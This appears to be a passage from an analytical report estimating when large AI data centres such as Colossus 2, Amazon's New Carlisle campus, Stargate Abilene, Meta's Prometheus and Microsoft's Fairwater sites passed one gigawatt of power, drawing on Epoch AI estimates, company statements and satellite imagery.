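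SpaceX itself used a figure of 80% in the March draft to estimate the size of the world market for AI computing. It divided a forecast of data centre demand in 2030 by a target PUE of 1.2 and by 1.3 kilowatts per chip, then assumed that customers would use 80% of the resulting 104 million GPUs. The 80% is a general industry assumption, not a measurement from Memphis. If Colossus 2 achieved a PUE of 1.2, its facility power would be lower than Epoch AI estimates, and by the same interpolation it would have passed a gigawatt in late May instead of around the 10th.

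Electricity use is also a poor measure of how much useful work the chips do. Engineers measure this with model FLOPs utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into training the model. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3. The rest is lost to waiting for data, exchanging results and running operations that cannot use the chips' full speed, and the chips draw power throughout. Interruptions cause a separate loss. Google reported that its chips spent 93.4% of the Gemini 2.5 run computing, and some of that time was spent repeating earlier steps.

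At 40% utilisation, the roughly 1.5 million H100e that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in October would do as much training work as 590,000 H100s running at their theoretical peak. The comparison is only illustrative, because Meta measured utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic and Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations. A developer that used better software to raise utilisation from 30% to 40% would get a third more training from the same chips, without new buildings or more power capacity.

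## The Amazon and Anthropic campus at New Carlisle, Indiana

When Musk announced the first gigawatt training cluster, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle probably had more than twice the IT power of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the Indiana site at 626 MW and 471,000 H100e in January 2026, compared with 239 MW and 278,000 H100e in Memphis. New Carlisle was also short of a gigawatt, with about 750 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power passed a gigawatt in October 2026, but that date depends on an assumption about two buildings whose equipment was unfinished in the latest sharp satellite image.

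### Project Rainier

Project Rainier is the computing system Amazon is building for Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Amazon owns the New Carlisle campus and its chips, and Anthropic uses them. Amazon also designs the chips, which are called Trainium2. Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 Instances Now Generally Available* (2024) announced the project that December, promising "hundreds of thousands" of these chips and more than five times the computing power used for Anthropic's models at the time.

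The full plan is for 30 buildings on 1,200 acres of former farmland, drawing 2.2 GW, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Epoch AI numbers the buildings up to 32, so Amazon may have added two. The electricity comes from the regional grid, so unlike xAI in Southaven, Amazon did not have to build a power plant first.

Amazon uses "Project Rainier" for a system spread over several American data centres, but press reports often use it for the Indiana campus alone. The difference affects both the chip counts and which sites count as part of the cluster.

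### How the campus grew

| Date | Buildings in use | IT power | Computing capacity | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | 1–7 | 398 MW | 300,000 H100e | Roofs finished over five months earlier |
| 23 December 2025 | 1–11 | 626 MW | 471,000 H100e | Roofs finished over seven months earlier; generators and roof chimneys looked complete |
| 23 March 2026 | 1–16 | 910 MW | 686,000 H100e | Time that earlier buildings took from a similar state |
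| 19 October 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | Estimated roof date plus nine months |

These are Epoch AI's estimates, and a company disclosure supports only the first step. In an interview that Epoch AI dates to 17 October 2025, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that seven buildings held the chips, which matches the first row of the table.

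Garman's statement shows the chips were running by October, but not that they started in June. DataCenterNews reported that construction began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were working within seven months, which would mean April 2025. Amazon declared Project Rainier "fully operational" on 29 October, when 23 of the 30 planned buildings in Indiana were still to come. June is a reasonable guess between April and October.

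Epoch AI based the December increase on an image of four more buildings that looked finished, but it could not tell from the image whether the chips inside were working. An image from 9 February 2026 showed a few incomplete generators at buildings 12–16, so Epoch AI left those five out of the total. Incomplete generators are an imperfect sign that a building isn't running, because they are only for backup and a building on grid power could start without all of them. The March date for these buildings is inferred from how long earlier ones took.

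The last step, which takes the site past a gigawatt of IT power, has the weakest support. The roofs of buildings 17 and 18 were almost complete in the December image. Epoch AI assumed that builders needed another month, added its usual five months for fitting out, and added four more because the cooling units beside the buildings were unfinished. Its latest sharp image, from 3 June 2026, shows generators and cooling equipment still under construction. In an earlier version of its data, Epoch AI had expected the two buildings to start on 21 June.

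The total exceeds 1,000 MW by less than 4%, and Epoch AI's usual uncertainty factor of 1.4 gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW. The same factor puts the January figure between about 450 and 880 MW, so New Carlisle probably did not have a gigawatt of IT power when Musk posted.

### Estimating power without visible cooling

Satellite images of New Carlisle show how many buildings there are but little about how much power each one needs. Most of the buildings use outside air for cooling and have little visible equipment, so Epoch AI cannot rely on counting fans to estimate their power needs. Amazon says its data centres in St. Joseph County, which includes New Carlisle, use no cooling water from October to March and need it for only a few hours on an average day in the warmer months.

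Air permits for the backup generators are the best substitute. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *New Source Construction and Part 70 Operating Permit* authorises Amazon to build and run equipment at one New Carlisle address, and a second address has its own permit. Global Energy Monitor's *Project Rainier power station* uses state permits to estimate backup capacity at about 654 MW for each of two phases, or 1,308 MW in total. If the generators can carry the whole load, that capacity would support 1,090 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2, about 5% more than Epoch AI's estimate for the 18 buildings.

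The close match does not independently confirm that estimate. Epoch AI's figure for IT power is 79% of backup capacity for both the existing buildings and the planned expansion, which has 888 MW of IT power against 1,124.5 MW of generators. Epoch AI based the expansion figure on an air permit, and the identical ratio suggests that it did much the same for the existing buildings.

Permits are also a poor guide to timing. According to the Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026), Amazon was still applying in September 2026 to add two generators and modify others. The backup generators don't provide everyday power. Global Energy Monitor lists them as an operating power station, but Amazon told ABC57's *The Real Story* that they run only about ten hours a year on average, mostly for tests and maintenance.

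Amazon told Indiana's utility regulator that the finished campus would have a capacity of 2,250 MW and could have a load factor (average use divided by maximum use) of 90%, according to a news article in the records of the Kentucky Public Service Commission. At 90%, the campus would average 2,025 MW and consume about 17.7 million megawatt-hours a year. This load factor is higher than the 60–80% that Epoch AI considers typical, though a developer has good reason to give a utility a high figure when asking it to reserve capacity.

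Cleanview's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* describes the first seven buildings as "consuming about 525 MW" in 2025. Cleanview probably got this figure by dividing the planned total of 2,250 MW equally among the 30 buildings, since seven-thirtieths of that total is exactly 525 MW. If so, the figure is a share of planned capacity rather than measured consumption. At a PUE of 1.2, it corresponds to about 438 MW of IT power, 10% above Epoch AI's 398 MW.

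### What Amazon and Anthropic claimed

Amazon and Anthropic have made claims about Rainier's size and number of chips, but neither appears to have claimed the first gigawatt cluster. In 2024 Amazon expected Rainier to be the largest reported AI cluster. Amazon called it "the world's largest AI supercomputer" when announcing a further $15 billion for data centres elsewhere in northern Indiana. Anthropic was more cautious in April 2026, describing it as "one of the largest compute clusters in the world".

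Outside analysts counted New Carlisle among the contenders to reach a gigawatt first, but they disagreed about its rank. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI ranked it first and SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

In April 2026, Amazon said Rainier had been larger than any other AI cluster when it launched. Whether that is true depends on the launch date and on which sites Rainier includes. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle became the largest single site by computing capacity on 23 June 2025, but that a Microsoft site in Atlanta overtook it on 14 October, two weeks before Amazon's launch announcement. New Carlisle was the largest again from 23 December to late February, including the day of Musk's post, when it had about 1.7 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

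Amazon's next target was for Anthropic to be using more than a million chips by the end of 2025, as Reuters' *Amazon launches AI infrastructure project, to power Anthropic's Claude model* (2025) reported on 29 October. Chief executive Andy Jassy repeated the target a day later in Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Amazon later updated its launch statement to say that Claude was on more than a million Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic gave the same figure in April 2026.

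The million chips in the target probably weren't all on the Indiana campus, although SiliconANGLE read it that way. At 500,000 chips in seven buildings, or about 71,000 each, the 11 buildings that Epoch AI counted in December would hold about 786,000. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, with about 214,000 H100e. At the same computing capacity per chip, that site would have about 357,000 Trainium2s. Together the two sites would have about 1.14 million chips, which fits the companies' statements.

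The companies' gigawatt figures also cover more than one campus. Jassy told investors that AWS had added more than 3.8 GW of power in twelve months, a figure for its whole cloud business. In April 2026 Anthropic said its new agreement with Amazon would bring "nearly 1GW" of Trainium capacity online by the end of the year, part of a total of up to 5 GW, but did not say where the capacity would be. By Epoch AI's estimates, New Carlisle gained only 411 MW of IT power between January and October, so much of that gigawatt would have to be elsewhere.

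### Less computing from each megawatt

In October 2026, New Carlisle had 83% of the IT power of Colossus 2 but only 55% of its computing capacity. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates and includes OpenAI's Abilene site for comparison.

| Site or part of a site | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, all 18 buildings | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 789 |
| New Carlisle, buildings 1–16 | 910 MW | 686,000 H100e | 754 |
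| New Carlisle, buildings 17–18 | 127 MW | 132,000 H100e | 1,039 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e | 1,184 |
| Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,237 |

The gap comes from the chips, not the outside-air cooling system, because IT power excludes cooling. New Carlisle has 500,000 Trainium2 chips on 398 MW of IT power, so each uses about 0.8 kW and provides about 0.6 H100e. A GB200 processor at Colossus 2 uses 2.18 kW and provides about 2.5 H100e. Matching one GB200 would take about four Trainium2s, which would use roughly 50% more power. New Carlisle's ratio is close to that of Colossus 1, which has older Nvidia chips.

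Amazon's simpler cooling offsets some of the difference. If New Carlisle's PUE is 1.2, it has about 660 H100e per megawatt of facility power, compared with roughly 880 at Colossus 2, which narrows the gap from a third to a quarter.

Buildings 17 and 18, the two newest, have far more H100e per megawatt than the other 16. Their ratio almost equals that of the planned expansion, which is about 1,045. Epoch AI assumes the expansion will use Amazon's next chip, the Trainium3, so it seems to have assumed Trainium3s in buildings 17 and 18 as well, although its summary of the site mentions only Trainium2s. The cooling units beside the two buildings would suit hotter chips, but Amazon has not confirmed which chips are inside.

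H100e per megawatt measures computing capacity relative to power, not value for money. Jassy said Trainium offers 30–40% better performance for its price than the alternatives, and a company can reasonably accept a higher electricity bill in exchange for cheaper chips. But because its ratio is lower, New Carlisle could reach a gigawatt before Colossus 2 and still have less computing capacity.

### Is it one training cluster?

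Amazon has published more about its network than SpaceX has about the links between its buildings. Each Trainium2 server has 16 chips. Fast direct connections called NeuronLinks join four servers into a 64-chip UltraServer, and a second network, Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), joins the UltraServers "inside and across data centers". This arrangement suits the way developers divide a training run.

In its 2024 announcement, Amazon described EFA as "petabit scale" and said it would support distributed training across hundreds of thousands of chips. A petabit per second is 1,000 terabits per second, about 30 times what a building would need to exchange results for a two-trillion-parameter model in one second. But Amazon did not say how much of that capacity runs between buildings, and if the figure is a total for the whole network, most of it could come from short links inside each building.

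Amazon's reference to connecting "tens of thousands" of UltraServers is loose, since half a million chips would fill only about 7,800 and a million about 15,600.

The strongest evidence for a single cluster is how Anthropic uses the chips. Jassy told analysts in October 2025 that Anthropic was training the next version of Claude "on 500,000 Trainium2 chips". Taken literally, this means one model was being trained on every chip then running in Indiana. But he said it in a spoken answer to a question, and Amazon's launch statement that week listed both training and inference among the workloads. Some of the chips were probably running inference, and separate training jobs may have shared the rest.

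Even so, New Carlisle has at least as good a claim to be a single training cluster as Colossus 2 does. Anthropic is the only user Epoch AI lists there, whereas SpaceX shares Colossus 2 with several customers. The first 16 buildings probably all have the same type of chip, which makes it easier to synchronize their work. Global Energy Monitor's coordinates place the two parts of the campus less than two kilometres apart, a distance a signal could cross in under 10 microseconds.

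Project Rainier as a whole is harder to classify. AWSInsider's *AWS Says Project Rainier Ushers New Era of AI Training Superclusters* (2025) describes a design that links data centres across the country rather than using one huge facility. The Mississippi site is roughly 1,100 kilometres from New Carlisle, about the same distance as between Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites. Amazon has not said how fast the connection is or named a training run that used both sites.

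If Amazon counted distant sites together, as SpaceX counted Colossus 1 and 2 in its March draft, it would have a strong claim to have reached a gigawatt first. Epoch AI puts the Mississippi site at 284 MW of IT power from June 2025, a date it again based on finished roofs. With New Carlisle's 626 MW, the total was 910 MW by 23 December, or about 1,090 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. Musk's post came more than three weeks later.

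## The OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft sites

Besides New Carlisle, four American sites were large enough in 2026 to compare with Colossus 2: OpenAI's at Abilene, Texas, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, and Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, near Atlanta and in Wisconsin. None of them had a gigawatt of facility power when Musk posted in January, although Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta each had more IT power than the 239 MW at Colossus 2. By early December, only Abilene had probably passed a gigawatt of facility power, and none had reached a gigawatt of IT power.

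The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of IT power at each site, from *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Meta Prometheus*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

| Site | Mid-January 2026 | Mid-June 2026 | Mid-September 2026 | End of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 206 MW | 412 MW | 618 MW | 824 MW (estimated) |
| Prometheus | 368 MW | 368 MW | 471 MW | 676 MW (projected) |
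| Fairwater Atlanta | 321 MW | 636 MW | 636 MW | 636 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 0 MW | 369 MW | 369 MW | 369 MW |

### Who owns and powers Abilene

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build data centres across the United States. The developer Crusoe is building the campus in a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl and with Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to Crusoe (2025). Oracle owns the Nvidia chips inside. OpenAI uses the chips but does not own the buildings. Each of the eight buildings holds about 50,000 Blackwell GPUs.

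The site takes power from the Texas grid and from gas turbines next to the buildings. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe obtained a permit for a 360 MW gas plant there in 2024. Oracle (2025) said in a fact sheet dated 23 September that the turbines would eventually serve as backup.

The same fact sheet said Abilene was on track to give OpenAI "the world's largest supercluster when fully built", and that the last seven buildings should be complete in mid-2026. The claim was about the finished size, not about reaching a gigawatt first. One building was running at the time. A week later Crusoe announced that the two-building first phase was "up and running". Epoch AI thinks the second building was not fully in use until 24 December, because a September image still showed trucks and construction equipment beside it.

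In January 2026 Abilene therefore had two working buildings, with 206 MW of IT power and about 288 MW of facility power. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* reports that winter weather early that year disrupted the liquid cooling and took buildings offline for several days.

### How a 1.2 GW site holds 824 MW of computers

Crusoe has described Abilene as a 1.2 GW site since March 2025, when it announced six more buildings, bringing the total to eight, and gave that figure as the "total power capacity". Epoch AI puts the IT power of the same eight buildings at 824 MW when finished.

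The law firm Kirkland & Ellis, which advised Blue Owl on the project, has used both measures without saying so. Its *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025) calls the first two buildings a 206 MW data centre, or 103 MW each. Its *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) then calls all eight a 1.2 GW campus, or 150 MW each. A reader could reasonably conclude that the six later buildings were much larger than the first two.

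Oracle's figures from September 2026 rule that out. It told investors that six buildings represented 618 MW, which is 103 MW each, and 75% of total capacity. The total must then be

618 MW ÷ 0.75 = 824 MW

So Oracle was counting IT power, and Crusoe was counting facility power. Dividing 1,200 by 824 gives a PUE of 1.46, slightly above Epoch AI's default of 1.4. A high figure is plausible because Texas summers are hot and the closed-loop cooling system does not evaporate water. Epoch AI's separate estimate of 147 MW of facility power per building comes to 1,176 MW for all eight. The site's two substations are rated at 200 MW and 1 GW, which also adds up to 1.2 GW.

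Abilene can therefore exceed a gigawatt of facility power but not of IT power. At 147 to 150 MW per building, six buildings would need 882 to 900 MW, and the seventh would take the site past a gigawatt.

### How Oracle corrected the estimates

Epoch AI has twice revised its figures for Abilene in response to statements from Oracle, first down and then up. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the site at 0.6 GW of facility power, assuming that four buildings were working. In an image from 24 March, the third and fourth buildings looked complete, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two.

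Five days after the report, Oracle wrote that "200MW is already operational" at Abilene. That matched the IT power of two buildings, and Oracle had said in March that two were in operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*. Epoch AI halved its estimate to 0.3 GW. According to its *Changelog*, it also moved the date for four working buildings from 1 April to late May, and the date for the last two from July to November.

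The upward correction came from Oracle's earnings call on 10 September. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* reported that Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer. Epoch AI had counted only four, and it didn't raise its total until 28 October.

Magouyrk's other numbers suggest that even the revised date for the third and fourth buildings is slightly early. He said Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. That implies about 69,000 from March to May and 200,000 over the six months, which is the capacity of four buildings. If Oracle delivered none of those buildings' chips before March, it had filled only about 1.4 of them by the end of May, and the site had roughly 350 MW of IT power, not the 412 MW that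 Epoch AI assigns to 23 May. Cleanview also found that the third and fourth buildings were not yet online in June.

Oracle has not confirmed the last step, to 824 MW, and Magouyrk gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI estimated that the eighth building would start operating on 1 November, because it looked in March 2026 much as the third had in September 2025, and Epoch AI had once expected the third to start about seven months after that image. It has since moved the third building's start to late May, eight months after the image, and the same reasoning would now put the eighth in late November. Abilene probably passed a gigawatt of facility power in November, but it could have been later.

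A mistake like the one in April is also possible at New Carlisle, where Epoch AI dates most of the growth by how finished the buildings look. At Abilene, two buildings looked finished from above at least two months before they were in full use. Amazon has published no building-by-building figures for 2026 that could be used to check for a similar error in Indiana.

### Abilene as a training cluster

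Crusoe says a single network will join all eight buildings of the finished campus and connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Oracle said in October 2025 that this network could also link several data centres into clusters of more than a gigawatt. SpaceX has not described the links between its Memphis buildings in comparable terms.

Magouyrk told investors in September that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released, "was trained at our site in Abilene". He did not say how many chips the run used. But OpenAI must have finished most of the training before the sixth building was ready, so the run cannot have used a gigawatt of facility power, even if it used every chip on the site.

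### Why Abilene fell behind schedule

In May 2025 Crusoe expected to energise the whole campus by mid-2026. By March 2026 it was promising completion by the end of the year (Crusoe, 2026). Cleanview blames the delay on Stargate's decision to build its own power plants, and argues that Amazon got ahead in Indiana because it used the grid.

The evidence from Abilene supports this only in part. The gas plant looked complete in the image from 24 March, before the third and fourth buildings were working, so a lack of turbines probably did not delay them that spring. The larger substation, which connects the site to the grid, looked nearly complete in January. Colossus 2 is a counterexample to the general argument because it roughly doubled its facility power between April and June using only gas turbines.

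Cleanview has a stronger case on cost. It estimates that a data centre without chips costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt, and reports that Crusoe's chief executive gave a figure of $19.2 billion including the gas plants.

OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW in early 2026, and Microsoft took the neighbouring land. Crusoe is building two data centres for Microsoft there, each with 336 MW of IT power, and a 900 MW power plant. It expects to energise the first data centre in mid-2027. Crusoe still advertises a 2.1 GW site by counting both campuses, but that total would cover two customers with separate sets of chips.

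### Meta's Prometheus

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that Meta was on track to be the first AI lab to bring a cluster of more than a gigawatt online. He cited SemiAnalysis for the prediction and said the cluster, Prometheus, would start up in 2026. Two months later SemiAnalysis instead called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt data centre, though neither site had reached a gigawatt by then.

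Meta owns the chips at Prometheus, which Epoch AI believes are Nvidia B300s, and is their only user. The buildings stretch the full length of a business park in New Albany, Ohio. Some are conventional data centres, others belong to the developers QTS and Vantage, and many are weatherproof tents that Meta can put up faster than permanent structures. Epoch AI counts the buildings as one data centre, but that does not establish that Meta can use them all for one training run.

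It is not obvious which buildings belong in the total for Meta's Prometheus site. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) cites Epoch AI as saying that Prometheus began as a conventional data centre in 2017 and that the plans changed in early 2025. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed five of Meta's ordinary data centres and one tent from its count, after an expert familiar with the project said that the tent was not for AI and that the five buildings were not the ones Meta had refitted with 129,000 H100s. This lowered Epoch AI's figure for planned computing capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

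The first Prometheus building in the current count started operating around 14 October 2025, with 76 MW of IT power. By 18 January 2026, the day after Musk's post, an image showed five more buildings with all their equipment in place and little construction around them. Epoch AI counts them as operational from that date, which brought the site to 368 MW. It then stayed at that level for more than seven months.

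### Tents without electricity

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Prometheus would pass a gigawatt of facility power in May 2026. Its current timeline shows 368 MW of IT power for that month, which is about 440 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2 or 515 MW at 1.4, roughly half the forecast.

The most visible cause was late power plants. Meta's tents depend on dedicated gas plants, and the first two, Socrates South and Socrates North, each serve six tents. By 18 May five of the southern tents looked structurally complete, but construction continued around them and at the plant. The northern tents were finished by the end of August but also had no power.

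Infrared drone video from 31 August showed the first tents in use. The roof vents of four southern tents were bright with heat, while those of the other two were not. Turbines totaling 138.8 MW of capacity were running at Socrates South, about 69% of the plant's 200 MW, which is consistent with four of six tents (67%) being in use. Epoch AI raised its estimate to 471 MW, an increase of about 26 MW per tent.

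Late turbines cannot account for the whole shortfall. If both gas plants had been running in May, with all 12 tents in use, the site would have had 676 MW of IT power, or 811 to 946 MW of facility power, still less than a gigawatt. The forecast probably included some of the buildings that Epoch AI later removed, and it may have assumed that Vantage would finish its buildings sooner. The first Vantage building was still under construction at the end of August.

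Epoch AI listed Prometheus at 676 MW in its late November ranking. This matches its 2 October projection for 30 November, the date when it expected both gas plants to be fully working. It based that date on company and regulatory documents with phrases such as "late 2026". Drone images from 8 September showed a full set of turbines at Socrates North, but none were running. The last observed figure is therefore 471 MW, and 676 MW is correct only if both plants started on time.

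676 MW is still well short of Zuckerberg's gigawatt. Epoch AI projects that the site will pass a gigawatt of facility power in January 2027 if its PUE is 1.4, or in July 2027 if it is 1.2. The site will not have a gigawatt of IT power until July 2028, when a third gas plant should be ready to supply the last six tents.

Epoch AI also cut its satellite estimate of Prometheus's computing capacity by 45% within a few months. In June 2026 it named the site the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity from 28 May, with about 760,000 H100e. The current timeline lists 419,000 H100e for the same date and no longer ranks the site first at any point. Most of the change comes from the tents, which looked ready from above, but the later infrared images showed which ones were producing heat.

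### Fairwater Atlanta

Microsoft's Atlanta site is in Fayetteville, Georgia, and runs on grid power. QTS built it, and Microsoft is the tenant. Microsoft owns the site's GB200 chips, which Epoch AI thinks both Microsoft and OpenAI use.

Microsoft announced the opening of its Atlanta site on 12 November 2025 and described it as the company's first AI "super factory", according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft brings Atlanta-based AI ‘super factory’ online* (2025). Epoch AI dates the first two buildings to 14 October. Their 321 MW of IT power was still the site's total in January 2026. Two more buildings brought the site to 636 MW in mid-June. In May, Epoch AI had seen equipment lying around one of them and judged that engineers were still testing it.

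Microsoft did not claim gigawatt capacity for its Atlanta site. It declined to tell The Wall Street Journal (2025) how much electricity the site would use, and used "multigigawatts" only to describe the whole Fairwater network. A manager at the company said it was spreading the load to avoid straining any one utility's grid. Concentrating a record amount of power at one site would conflict with that strategy.

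In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Fayetteville would reach about a gigawatt of facility power in March 2026, though it called the site a borderline case. All four buildings are now working, and their 636 MW of IT power corresponds to about 763 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2, or 890 MW at 1.4. Epoch AI expects no further growth there, so it must have lowered its estimate of the finished site rather than delayed the completion date. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will be their tenant.

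### Fairwater Wisconsin

On 18 September 2025, Microsoft called its unfinished site at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, the world's most powerful AI data centre, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft builds world's most powerful AI datacenter in Wisconsin*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the site housed hundreds of thousands of GB200s in a single cluster with ten times the performance of the fastest existing supercomputer.

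None of that was running in January 2026. The first building looked complete in an image from 28 January, but Microsoft's announcements indicated it was not yet fully operational. Epoch AI dates the opening to 16 April, based on a post by Microsoft, and puts the building's IT power at 369 MW. According to Baxtel, a data centre directory, it was unclear in April whether the whole facility was working, so Epoch AI's date may be too early.

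Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later said the site was "fully operational" and had made Wisconsin "home to the world's most powerful supercomputer". Epoch AI puts the site's total computing capacity at 446,000 H100e, below the 686,000 that New Carlisle already had in March and the 556,000 that Colossus 2 had by early April. Smith may instead have meant the largest set of chips on one tightly connected network, which those totals do not measure.

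Nadella's chip count also seems to include more than the first building. Each GB200 at Colossus 2 needs 2.18 kW of IT power, and at that rate the first building's 369 MW would supply about 169,000 chips. A second building of the same size, which Epoch AI expects in February 2027, would bring the total to about 338,000.

The site uses grid power, and the regional grid operator had planned for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026. *Mount Pleasant*, an online reference page about the campus, lists the first Fairwater facility at 450 MW. That is 1.22 times Epoch AI's estimate of IT power, so it is probably the facility power. With two buildings, the site would have about 885 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. Microsoft would pass a gigawatt there only with the next nine buildings. Epoch AI expects those in 2028, and they would bring IT power to 2,263 MW.

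From mid-June 2026, the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites together had about 1,005 MW of IT power. Microsoft has linked them for training, but they count as a gigawatt cluster only if the definition allows distant sites.

### Google and China

Google has more total computing capacity than any of these sites, but it is spread across too many sites for any one of them to hold the record. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, 13 working Google sites total about 1.7 million H100e, more than Colossus 2 had even in October. The largest, at Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* groups four Google campuses in Ohio into one cluster, but the campuses are in three counties.

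Huawei's Horinger site, the largest in China that Epoch AI has described in detail, had 42 MW of IT power in January 2026 and 170 MW from August. Its 81,000 H100e are about 5% of the October figure for Colossus 2. A larger Chinese site may exist. In July 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* relayed a Bloomberg report that the developer Z.ai had finished building a 1 GW data centre and switched on part of it. The report cited one unnamed person and gave no location, so it can't be checked against satellite images. Even if the report is accurate, only part of the site was running six months after Musk's post.

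## Which site reached one gigawatt first under each measure

Epoch AI estimates that no data centre had a gigawatt of facility power or IT power when Musk posted in January 2026. Amazon's New Carlisle campus was probably the first to pass a gigawatt of facility power, around 23 March, and Colossus 2 followed between early April and mid-June. Either site could have been first by IT power. Colossus 2 has a clearer lead on stricter measures, such as the power of the AI servers alone, but it reached a gigawatt on those only months after the post.

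### The sites in mid-January 2026

The table uses the site timelines that Epoch AI published between June and November 2026. Facility power is IT power multiplied by 1.2 for Amazon and by 1.4 for the Memphis and Abilene sites. The table gives a range for Meta and Microsoft because other companies built or own some of their buildings, so either multiplier could apply.

| Site | IT power | Facility power | Computing capacity |
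|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 626 MW | 751 MW | 471,000 H100e |
| Prometheus | 368 MW | 442–515 MW | 419,000 H100e |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 476 MW | 276,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 321 MW | 385–449 MW | 388,000 H100e |
| Colossus 2 | 239 MW | 335 MW | 278,000 H100e |
| Abilene | 206 MW | 288 MW | 255,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 0 MW | 0 MW | 0 H100e |

Colossus 2 was about seventh in the world by IT power. Besides the four sites above it in the table, Epoch AI lists 339 MW at Google's site in New Albany, Ohio, and 284 MW at Amazon's in Madison County, Mississippi. xAI's older Memphis site also had more IT power than Colossus 2.

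Colossus 2 ranked higher by computing capacity because it had newer chips. In the June 2026 version of Epoch AI's list, it was fourth, behind New Carlisle, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta, and just ahead of Colossus 1. Epoch AI has since changed its January figures for several rivals, but the order is the same in the later timelines in the table.

Colossus 2's fourth place is not certain. The Prometheus figure comes from an image taken on 18 January, the day after Musk's post. If Meta's newest buildings were not yet running on the 17th, Colossus 2 would move up to third. It could also move down, because Epoch AI later added sites missing from the June list. One of them, QTS's Richmond 1, had 238 MW of IT power in January, 1 MW less than Colossus 2.

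### The sites in late November 2026

Ten months later, three sites had passed a gigawatt of facility power and two had passed a gigawatt of IT power, according to Epoch AI's late November figures.

| Site | IT power | Facility power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | about 1,680 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW | 818,000 H100e |
| Abilene | 824 MW | 1,176 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |
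| Prometheus | 676 MW | 811–946 MW | 770,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 763–890 MW | 769,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW | 443–517 MW | 446,000 H100e |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 476 MW | 276,000 H100e |

Abilene's facility power is eight times Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW per building. The figures for New Carlisle, Abilene and Prometheus each include buildings that Epoch AI expected to be running by then but had not confirmed.

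Colossus 2's IT power rose about fivefold from January, while that of its main rival, New Carlisle, rose by two-thirds. By late November, Colossus 2 accounted for about 8% of the 15.7 GW of IT power at the 99 sites in the database.

### When each site passed a gigawatt

| Measure | First site past 1 GW | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | New Carlisle, about 23 March 2026 (probable) | Colossus 2, between 6 April and 15 June; Abilene, about November |
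| IT power | Undetermined | Colossus 2, between 15 June and 28 October; New Carlisle, about 19 October |
| GPU server power | Colossus 2, between 15 June and 28 October | None by late November |
| Average facility power in use | Probably Colossus 2, in the second half of 2026 | Possibly New Carlisle, from October |

At a PUE of 1.2, New Carlisle needed 833 MW of IT power to pass a gigawatt of facility power. It had 626 MW in December. Buildings 12–16 then added 284 MW, or about 57 MW each, so the campus passed a gigawatt when the fourth of those five buildings started running. Epoch AI estimates that all five were in use by 23 March, which gives

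910 MW × 1.2 = 1,092 MW

By May, Epoch AI's database listed the New Carlisle campus at 1.1 GW, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

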